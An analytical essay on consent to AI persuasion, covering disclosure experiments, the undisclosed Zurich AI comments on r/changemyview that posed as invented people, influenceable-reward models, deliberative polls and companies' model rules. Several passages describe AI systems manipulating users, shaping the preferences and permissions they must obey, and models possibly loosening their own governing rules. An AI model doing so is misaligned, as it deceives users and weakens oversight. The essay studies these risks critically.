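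Halving the effect doesn't mean that half of it was illegitimate, because everyone talked to the same chatbot, and people who know its aim may dismiss good evidence along with bad. A health service that used a chatbot to correct a myth about vaccines would have reason to regret that loss. The loss might also be smaller for an honest persuader. Participants were told that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, which is alarming in itself, and a chatbot acting with permission wouldn't need such orders. The experiment tested all parts of the disclosure together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Naming the AI's side had no detectable effect beyond that of Orchinik and Rand's general warning, so reminding people that somebody may be trying to persuade them could account for most of the reduction.

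Defaults can still influence people who have been told about them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in hypothetical medical directives with one type of end-of-life care already selected. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found in 2018 that a default donation to climate protection worked about as well whether or not they told people that it might influence them, what it was for, or both.

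A company can therefore explain a default fully and still steer people with it. This makes honest consent to defaults easy to get, but disclosure does little to protect the user. If the chatbot puts a note beside the ticked "support" on her consultation form, she may read and understand it and still leave the tick there. Where the answer matters, it would be better to leave the box empty and make her choose.

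### What EU law makes companies disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires less disclosure than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave people in their instructions. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. The article also covers marking AI-generated content, disclosing deepfakes, and telling people when a system is trying to recognise their emotions.

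The article requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but not that it is trying to persuade, for whom, or towards what. Knowing that the chatbot was an AI made no measurable difference in the experiment, and the article omits the facts that did. A label may still be useful in a news feed, where readers can't easily tell who wrote something. People may also have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't make them harder to persuade.

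Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's rules on political advertising. Advertisers must label political ads, name the sponsors, and explain the main reasons for any targeting that uses personal data. The rules don't cover chatbots. If a similar law did, regulators would have to check what companies disclosed, because a campaign that wanted to mislead people could write a harmless-looking set of instructions for the card.

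### Agreeing now to influence later

Ticking the box is also a form of *advance consent*, because it permits later influence in a form nobody yet knows. The loosest version medical researchers use is broad consent, in which, for example, someone who donates blood for one study lets researchers use it in future ones. Permission to try to change someone's mind is much broader, because an AI system may adapt to what it learns about the person and alter her opinions, which later studies of her blood can't do. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving their doctors such open-ended permission.

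Some research works only if participants don't know exactly what is happening. For example, placebo researchers often need participants to believe that an inert cream relieves pain. David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed *authorized deception*, in which participants agree beforehand to be misled about some part of the study, without knowing which part, and get a full explanation afterwards. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz found in 2010 that asking for this permission did not reduce the placebo effect on pain.

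A user might similarly ask her chatbot to slip one bad argument into their conversations each week, to find out whether she notices. Telling her which one would defeat the purpose, so she has to agree to the deception in general. The arrangement is defensible if it covers one kind of trick for a fixed period and ends with a list of the bad arguments. The placebo study also has an ethics committee that reviews it and limits the harm it can do. A company with something to sell has no such committee, and it should not be able to describe ordinary covert persuasion as authorized without an outside check and a prompt explanation.

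*Dynamic consent* lets people make decisions over time instead of agreeing to everything in advance. In 2015 Jane Kaye and colleagues described it for biobanks, which store tissue and data for research. People whose samples are stored can follow new projects online and give, refuse or change their permission as they go. This suits a chatbot that adapts to its user better than the alternatives do, because the chatbot is already talking to her and can ask when something changes. The drawback is that people get tired of being asked. Those who ignore one privacy notice will not read forty requests a month, and they may start agreeing just to make the questions stop.

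The chatbot could therefore ask only before changes that a user would plausibly care about. If she has agreed to hear objections about transport policy, it needn't ask before each one. It should ask before it argues on behalf of a sponsor, moves to a subject such as her marriage, starts to use what she has told it about her children, or raises an issue that is about to go to a vote.

Some people want to give permission that they cannot later withdraw. In a psychiatric *self-binding directive*, someone with a condition such as bipolar disorder asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she objects at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder and found that 82% endorsed such directives. Most supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

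The directives rely on a change that the person has been through before and that others can recognise. A change of opinion has no such marker. If the user asks the chatbot in January to keep arguing for the driving charge whatever she says later, and in March she tells it to stop, she may have thought of a better objection, and nobody has grounds to treat her as ill. A friend who has promised to talk a woman out of returning to an abusive partner is in a stronger position than the chatbot, because they both know from experience what will happen when she wavers. Even so, the friend can only try to persuade her, and she can end the conversation.

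When the influence is meant to change someone's opinions or keep them attached to a product, they should therefore be able to withdraw consent at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that even if patients can waive some consent rights, such as hearing about every risk, they may not be able to waive others, including the right to take back permission for an intrusion on the body. Stopping a conversation is also far safer than stopping an operation halfway, so companies can't argue that withdrawal would be dangerous. The control for withdrawing should be outside the conversation, because if the widower has to tell his companion chatbot to stop persuading him, it gets another chance to make him feel guilty.

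Withdrawing consent, even quickly, can't undo the influence a person has already been under. A biobank can destroy a donor's sample if she asks, but a user who withdraws permission in March keeps the opinions she formed in February. The chatbot could at least give her a list of what it argued, on whose behalf and with what evidence, so that she can reconsider those opinions.

### A forum that asks for persuasion

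In r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and explicitly ask others to argue them out of it. The rules require posters to be open to changing their minds, and posters award a symbol called a delta to comments that succeed.

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum without telling its users. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent. A draft of the results reported that the comments earned deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, at three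 to six times the human rate.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the experiment was important enough to justify doing so. After the protests, they decided not to publish.

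Members had agreed to hear arguments against their views from strangers, some of whom would probably be lying about themselves, but not from software that had studied their old posts, which a public rule prohibited. Their consent therefore fails on disclosure, regardless of understanding or voluntariness. It also fails on authorization, because the invitation covered only people who followed the rules.

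The purpose of asking for consent is to let people refuse, and many of the members might have ignored the comments or left if they had known that AI wrote them. This matters even if, as a defender of the experiment could point out, AI labels seem to make little difference to persuasion and the members would probably have changed their minds just as often. The invented identities are a separate wrong. A man who changes his view on sexual violence because a survivor seems to have disagreed with him is relying on testimony that was made up.

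The researchers had better options. The moderators noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. With the moderators' agreement, the Zurich team could also have asked for volunteers willing to receive some undisclosed AI replies over the next few months, then given them a full list at the end. That would have been authorized deception of the kind placebo researchers use. The volunteers would have been fewer and more suspicious, and the results would have applied less well to people who don't expect an AI. They also could not have agreed on behalf of everyone else who read the threads, which are public.

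## What if the AI shapes the preferences it is meant to obey?

A chatbot that must follow its user's influence preferences can gain more freedom to persuade her by changing those preferences. Suppose the user with the consultation form has refused moving stories. Over the next few weeks, the chatbot occasionally remarks that good policy takes imagination as well as figures. It then asks whether she would like to "meet the people behind the numbers", and she says yes, which gives it permission to tell the stories. She means it, she knows what a moving story is, and she gives the same answer a month later, but the chatbot helped to produce that answer.

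An AI system can shape its users' preferences without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes *preference laundering*, in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want over a long period of use. A company that only wants to make a permission request clearer might test ten versions and keep the one that most users accept. It would then be selecting the wording that is most effective at getting users to agree.

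Training can have the same effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which language models trained to win positive feedback from users learned to manipulate them to get it. These models often scored little worse than others on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Permission is also a kind of feedback, so a chatbot rewarded whenever a user loosens her settings could learn to get her to loosen them.

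Some researchers shape people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to express preferences in a way that fits the mathematical model a training method assumes. That may make the training data more useful, but a permission page that coached users on how to answer would be much harder to defend.

Companies could easily miss such changes if they relied on user ratings. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised AI changed people's behaviour without detectably changing how they evaluated the AI. People whose AI used personal context reported feeling more influenced, but noticing the influence did not seem to help them resist it.

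### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a standard model of decision-making, the *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A *reward function* scores each step, and the AI looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and in this model it never changes.

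Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her judgement, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of *θ* has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person can score the same step differently. The AI's action *a* now affects both *s* and *θ*, and the model specifies how likely each new pair (*s′*, *θ′*) is given *s*, *θ* and *a*. An AI can therefore raise its score by doing what the person wants or by changing her so that she gives higher scores.

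Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, much like a psychiatric self-binding directive. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continually encouraging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, and she ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. The earlier Alice would have been horrified.

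Suppose the earlier Alice scores the soothing at −5, the later Alice scores it at +8, and both score being left alone at 0. Whether soothing her is better than leaving her alone then depends on whose judgement counts.

| The AI's rule | Score for soothing her | Score for leaving her alone | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the initial self's score | −5 | 0 | Leaves her alone |
| Maximise the final self's score | +8 | 0 | Soothes her |
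| Act only if no self objects | −5 and +8 | 0 and 0 | Leaves her alone |

One possible compromise is to add the two scores, which favours soothing by 3 points. This assumes that a point means the same to both Alices, which philosophers and economists dispute. It also rewards exaggeration. If the earlier Alice knew about the rule, she could change her −5 to −50, and the later Alice could answer with +80. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

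The sum also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. Suppose it scores each moment by the preferences Alice has at that moment. Soothing subtracts 5 points once, then adds 8 at every later step where the AI continues it, so the gain grows with time. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the changed person's long-run average score would be higher than anything the AI could achieve without changing her, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her.

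Making an AI short-sighted does not reliably stop it from shaping users' preferences. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users trust its recommendations less. YouTube tried planning further ahead, partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon lets a system take into account the later harmful effects of influencing users, but it also gives the system time to influence them more slowly.

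### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's preferences change.

| Objective | Whose judgement the AI uses | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
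| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock her in to what she wanted then |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on her natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she changes | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
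| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone has declared correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | All the versions she could become | Inaction may be the only option |

They conclude that every objective either leads to influence people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. Standard training on human feedback most resembles the second objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them.

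A person's initial preferences are a less safe guide for an AI than they seem. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that could turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already one when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI pushes him into that life and, when he turns out to hate it, keeps him there because his earlier self wanted it.

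These results matter for user-set limits. A chatbot that follows its user's current settings can gain by changing them, much as it can under real-time reward. If it must always follow her January settings, it can't gain this way, but she can no longer learn from experience that moving stories help her.

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This permits some influence, such as offering Alice a cookery course that her earlier self scores at +1 and her later self at +8. But a single self's objection rules a policy out, and people often object to things they later value. A student who finds statistics tedious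 might score a demanding course at −5 and, after coming to love the subject, at +8, the same scores as for soothing Alice.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with another example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores them at +100 and −100. Bob's scores in the conspiracy theory example are identical. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other AI to leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both.

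One could object that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, though they doubt that an AI could collect everything relevant in practice. They also admit that their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the move from one self to another. The model could then represent these preferences directly, but the scores would also depend on *θ*, so the AI could change them too.

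### Looking at how the change happened

The researcher Nora Ammann calls this the *value change problem*. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems have growing power to affect those values. In her essay series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

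Ammann judges a change by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are good. As a first attempt, she proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the better able she is to slow, stop or reverse it. This distinguishes the student who signs up for statistics from the case where Alice's assistant soothes her without saying why. It also avoids choosing between the person's earlier and later selves.

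Giving people better information would resolve only some of these cases. When someone changes her mind because she learned something, an AI can try to work out what she would want if she knew more. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's preferences drift, or change because she deliberately takes up a new way of life, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so more information wouldn't settle which set should guide the AI.

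Kanwal and Tran propose limits on influence that apply before the AI tries to satisfy anyone. They list five:

1. The AI should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
2. She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
3. The AI should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
4. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
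5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit would not protect Alice, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement from the person's final state, and by then Alice approves. The third limit must protect her instead. It compares her preferences at each moment with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. One cap applies to the gap at any moment and another to the sum of the gaps over time. Kanwal and Tran describe the first cap as a limit on speed, but as written it would also stop a slow change that had gone far enough. The second cap penalises lasting changes. If a lesson moves a student one point from the baseline and she stays there, the change uses up one point of the allowance at every later step.

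They propose choosing a baseline to suit the setting. For an AI tutor, the right comparison may be a human tutor, so that only the difference in their influence counts. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which influences are normal before the calculation can start.

Kanwal and Tran call these five limits meta-preferences, although no individual user has to hold them. Designers would set them for everyone, and Kanwal and Tran accept that others could reasonably choose different ones. The proposal therefore avoids the circularity by relying partly on fixed limits that the AI can't loosen by persuading a user. Someone who wants each person's answers to bind the AI has good reason to accept at least one such limit, a ban on manipulating those answers, because manipulated answers may no longer be the person's own.

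### Education, grief and conversion

Education is the easiest of these cases. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' preferences about how to learn can rest on false ideas about learning, and that correcting those ideas changes the preferences. An AI tutor that corrected them would make the student's beliefs more accurate, and an adult could drop the course whenever she liked. Most schoolchildren can't, yet few people think teaching them to enjoy reading is illegitimate. So self-direction can't be the whole test, at least for people who are still learning to direct themselves.

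Grief is a problem for any rule that defers to the initial self. Suppose the widower, in the first month after his wife's death, feels that enjoying anything would betray her, and tells his companion chatbot never to cheer him up. A year later he might be glad if it had stopped following that instruction. Grief often eases without any AI, so a rule based on how he would naturally have changed works better here than one that holds him to his first instruction. But natural change is a poor standard for people whose grief doesn't ease. The chatbot could ask him from time to time whether the instruction still suits him, and otherwise leave the pace to him. If it kept him grieving because lonely users stay subscribed, it would be preventing a legitimate change.

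Conversion is the hardest case. A woman who joins a strict religious community may be grateful for the change, while her earlier self would have been appalled. If she leaves ten years later, the judgements may reverse. Approval in hindsight proves little, because members of a coercive sect may approve too. The limit on factual errors doesn't help much, since Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it. A cap on the size of the change would forbid nearly all conversions, including those that follow years of thought.

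We can still ask how the change happened. Could she hear from critics, did she know what those influencing her wanted from her, and could she have walked away? These questions don't settle every case, because some converts say the change came over them rather than being something they chose. But the answer is fairly clear if an AI hid its aim or discouraged her from talking to her friends.

A chatbot company can protect influence preferences without a complete theory of conversion, using a much narrower rule that lets the chatbot explain a setting when the user asks but not argue for loosening it. The user loses very little, since she can read arguments about chatbot settings elsewhere. The rule would also cover general arguments about how chatbots should behave, because AI conversations have already changed people's views on this.

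### Separating the asker from the persuader

The most direct remedy is to have something other than the chatbot ask the questions. The user's phone or an independent organisation could hold her settings and ask about them in fixed wording. The chatbot could read the settings but not change them. Kanwal and Tran's model can already represent this arrangement, because it separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, which designers and institutions control.

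The user shouldn't have to open another app every time she wants a story. The chatbot can tell her one when she asks and leave the setting as it was. Only a standing permission would need to go through the separate asker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and that the boundaries hold when the agent changes its plan. The study also found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how much they trust it and how tired they are. A persuasive chatbot can affect trust, and frequent requests can tire people out.

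Developers would have to build most of this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set their own permissions for AI agents and compared them with five commercial agents. They found large gaps in transparency and user control.

A separate asker keeps the chatbot from controlling the question, but the chatbot can still influence the user between questions. If it has spent a month praising imagination, that praise will still influence her when she reaches the neutral page. The company should therefore also avoid training the chatbot on permission rates. To check for drift, it could compare users who talk to the chatbot every day with a randomly chosen group who use a version that never tries to persuade. If the first group's limits loosened much faster, that would be evidence that the chatbot was the cause, even if nobody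 could tell which users it had affected.

Another remedy is to record people's answers before they first use the system. The chatbot can't have influenced these early answers, so the asker can compare later ones with them. But a user may have answered before she knew what a persuasive conversation was like, and treating her answer as final would stop her from revising it. It is better to use the early answer to notice changes and ask about them. If she refused in January to let the chatbot persuade her with stories and allows it in March, the asker could show her both answers and ask what changed.

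Researchers who study changing preferences have mostly considered causes other than the AI itself. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting people's answers when their views have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when the changes are random. Neither approach suits changes that the AI has caused. Giving more weight to recent answers would favour those the AI has had the most time to shape, and treating the changes as noise would ignore their direction.

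Cooling-off periods would help with sudden changes. A request to tighten a limit could take effect at once, and a request to loosen one only after a week. The delay would protect someone who gives in at midnight after an emotional conversation, but it would do little for Alice, who would be just as content a week later. In the expert-persuader experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded after five to ten months. A delay long enough to outlast the influence would be very inconvenient, and a chatbot in daily use could renew its influence in the meantime.

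Expiry dates have a similar weakness. Carroll and colleagues warn that even relearning people's preferences at intervals may not free someone an AI has already locked in. Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories. It is also safer to let permissions expire but keep most refusals in force until the user changes them. When a permission lapses, the chatbot has to hold back until the user renews it, whereas a lapsed refusal gives the chatbot more freedom just because the user forgot to reply.

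The user who never wants to hear disagreement is an exception, because her refusal keeps out information that might change her mind. Her refusal should still expire, and the separate asker should give her the list of what the chatbot has held back, so that it reaches her from outside the conversation. If she and Bob could also use a plain version of the chatbot for a few weeks before renewing, their answers would better reflect what they want without the usual version's influence.

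## How could many people's answers become a rule for an AI system?

A neutral asker can look after a user's settings only if the user has chosen some. Somebody still has to decide how a chatbot treats people who have never opened the settings page, and which limits nobody may switch off. Companies make most of these decisions now. For the public to make them instead, somebody has to combine many people's answers, including the mistaken ones, into one rule.

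### What people ask for without a list

People filling in a settings page choose from options that somebody else wrote. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026), Coelho and Hale examined what people ask for without such a list. Their 1,500 respondents, from 75 countries, had written a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The answers averaged 40 words.

Only 12 people wanted AI that tries to influence users, while 18% opposed it and four-fifths did not mention the subject. Coelho and Hale treat the answers as whatever came to mind first, and people may leave out things they take for granted, so not mentioning influence doesn't amount to permitting it. Some opponents were worried about bias and may still be happy for a chatbot to argue a case when they ask it to. The answers were also hard to sort. Two people who independently coded the same sample scored 0.49 for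 agreement across all the categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The figure is therefore a poor basis for a ban, but the wording of people's requests is useful. Many separated what an AI should do by default from what it may do on request. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". This was partly because they had been invited to describe different situations. Others wanted rules without exceptions, such as never recommending anything unfair or illegal. About 11% mentioned safety restrictions. Of these, roughly two-thirds wanted such restrictions and just under a quarter rejected them. Many of those with mixed feelings wanted to be able to override a restriction after seeing a warning.

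All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and few came from Africa, Asia or South America. They also had no chance to hear what anyone else thought.

### What people accept after discussing it

A deliberative poll gives people that chance. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed proposals about chatbots in small video groups. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys before and after the weekend but did not join the discussions.

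One proposal would let chatbots use a user's emotional cues "to help direct the conversation and offer the greatest potential support", but only if the user is informed. Participants rated it on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change in participants' average rating | Change in control group's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
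| Brazil | 64.1% | 68.0% | +0.48 | +0.49 |
| Germany | 67.0% | 76.3% | +0.40 | −0.22 |
| Spain | 57.8% | 69.2% | +0.70 | +0.09 |
| US | 54.8% | 61.3% | +0.12 | −0.03 |

Participants' average rating rose significantly in every country except the US. But the Brazilian control group's rating rose just as much, so the discussions probably did not cause the change in Brazil. Participants' ratings rose significantly more than the control group's only in Germany and Spain, where the difference was about 0.6 points.

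The 6.5-point rise in American support can be misleading on its own, because opposition also rose slightly, from 23.6% to 24.7%. On balance, the new supporters had previously been undecided or in the middle. Some Americans apparently formed a view over the weekend, but there is little sign that opponents changed their minds.

The comparison with the control group has weaknesses. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested in taking part, and only 39% of those invited did. The German control group already differed from the participants on 13 of 36 proposals before the weekend, though there was no detectable difference on this one. With 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two significant differences per country. The US had four and Spain had eleven, so the evidence that discussion changed minds is much stronger for Spain.

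The proposal's wording matters more than any of this, because it combines a method with a benefit ("the greatest potential support") and a safeguard (telling the user). The nudge surveys found that people often judge a method by its purpose, and the purpose here is kind. A participant who wanted a chatbot to notice that the widower is grieving and speak gently to him could vote yes, but she might be appalled if it used the same signs of grief to keep him subscribed or to win him over to the driving charge. The majorities in favour are therefore evidence about emotional support, but only weak evidence about emotional persuasion.

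The safeguard probably won many votes too. After the discussions, 51.7% of Americans agreed that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed, but only 18.7% agreed if the user is not. A safeguard is a good reason to change an answer, unlike a flattering description of the benefit.

Chang and colleagues also report answers that are hard to reconcile. One proposal would let people use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", if they are informed. Another would let people use chatbots in any legal way, whether or not they are informed. Anyone who accepts the second has little reason to reject the first, since a romance with a chatbot is legal and the first adds a safeguard. Yet after the discussions, 63.7% of Brazilians supported the second and only 37.7% supported the first. Mentioning romance seems to have made many people think of a use they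 had not considered.

In Germany, the gap between these two proposals shrank from 24 percentage points before the discussions to 10 afterwards, as one would hope if people were thinking carefully. In Brazil, it shrank only from 28 to 26. A weekend of discussion can make people's answers more consistent, but it doesn't reliably do so.

### Who runs the consultation

Meta has an interest in the answers because it offers its own chatbots and could gain from emotionally engaging ones. It chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. Meta says on its forums page that it invests in the forums and develops the briefing materials with Stanford and other outside experts. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 materials, which is a real protection, but Meta still helped prepare what people read before they voted on emotionally engaging chatbots.

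The votes also don't bind Meta, which describes the results as informing its products and policies. It gives the example of a tool for muting speech in its virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on harassment there.

Meta held another forum on AI in October 2024, this time about agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033.

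Two summaries of the 2024 forum emphasize different findings. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted users to actively choose what an agent remembers, and preferred this to a default setting or a single request for permission. They also wanted an agent to tell users when it was picking up on emotional cues and responding in humanlike ways. The leading conclusion of Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* is that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", as long as there is transparency and user control.

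Both summaries can be accurate. But a designer who had read only Stanford's would probably ask each user before switching on an agent's memory, while one who had read only Meta's might switch it on and let users turn it off. Whoever turns a poll into a rule has a good deal of discretion, even when the poll is fair. One remedy is to have participants vote on the exact text of the rule.

Sharing the work among companies may also help prevent slanted briefings. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought in Microsoft, PayPal, Oracle and others for a discussion among 503 people in India and the US. Competing companies are less likely to agree on a slant unless it benefits them all.

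### Using deliberation as a yardstick

Organisers cannot hold a deliberative poll for every new model, so Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest comparing a model's influence with the results of past polls. They reason that people who disagree about a policy may still agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to change one's mind about it. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as discussion did in those polls, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable.

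They tested this with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including the 2023 Meta forum. The other polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting rules. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

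Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, conversations with the chatbots tended to raise it too. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and the questions about chatbots, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

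Deliberation brought people's opinions closer together, but talking to a chatbot did not detectably do so. In the earlier polls, deliberation had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points, though this was not clearly more than in the travel group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the earlier polls, but it did not detectably change after people talked to a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot disagrees with people less than a group of strangers does.

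Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it rests on a fair process rather than on anyone's view of the right policy, but it measures where opinions end up on average. If deliberation had raised support for driving charges, a chatbot that raised support by inventing a child with asthma could score as well as one that used accurate figures. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may reach the same result in a different way, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark. It is better suited to identifying chatbots that need investigation, such as one that keeps moving its users towards opinions that benefit its maker while deliberation moves people the other way.

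The method also depends on recent polls. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since people last deliberated on it. A chatbot's answers can differ from an old poll's results because it has better information than the respondents had, and penalising it for that would be a mistake.

Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and one proposal was the Meta forum's item on emotional cues. Participants were therefore discussing rules for chatbots with a chatbot, and about 44% of them thought the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 1.30 points in either direction, compared with 0.94 on the political questions. Some of this movement occurs because people answer inconsistently when asked twice. Still, a company that used its own chatbot to consult people about limits on persuasion would be influencing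 their answers while collecting them.

The Meta forums had a milder version of this problem. An automated moderator managed the queue of speakers in the small groups and encouraged quiet people to talk. That is far from arguing for a proposal, but the organisers could easily check for an effect by giving some groups a human moderator.

Hewitt and colleagues also defined "informed" loosely, explaining in a note that it meant "somehow reminding or notifying" users that they were talking to an AI that somebody had designed in a particular way. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label of roughly this kind did not reduce persuasion, while showing people the chatbot's instructions halved it. People who voted for emotional cues with notice may have imagined a much stronger protection than the proposal offered.

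### The rules that companies have written

While these experiments go on, developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the defaults in the first version included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, this would discourage a chatbot from telling the user that ambulances are exempt from the driving charge.

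OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* has a more sensible rule, which is that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". A chatbot can correct a false belief without having an agenda, so this rule protects users without keeping them ignorant.

OpenAI's rules are largely defaults with exceptions. Users and developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can override most of the guidelines. But under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), customisation should never override a principle above the level of a "guideline". The company encourages outside developers to follow the same policy but does not require it.

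This arrangement gives exceptions to two groups with different interests. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's generally take priority, followed by the developer's and then the user's. Suppose a campaign for the driving charge builds a chatbot and tells it to argue for the charge, and a user tells it to stop. The campaign's instruction outranks hers unless a higher-priority rule protects her refusal. A rule based on influence preferences would have to reverse the order in this case, because the chatbot is trying to change her mind. A developer could still turn persuasion off for all users, but each user would have to turn it on for herself.

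OpenAI's firmest promise, made in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that it will never use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This promise is valuable to ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't cover someone who uses the same model on a campaign's website.

OpenAI defends leaving so much to users and developers by saying that it would otherwise be judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a fair reason for caution, but the company cannot avoid such judgements altogether, because it decides which rules are defaults and which nobody may change. Letting a campaign override a rule against one-sided argument is as much a moral decision as forbidding the override.

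Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors and thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Such people can spot a badly drafted rule on manipulation, but they have no special authority to decide whether an AI may use moving stories to persuade other people. If models help to write the rules that will govern them, the company also has to watch for models loosening those rules, as a chatbot might loosen its own user's settings, but on a larger scale.

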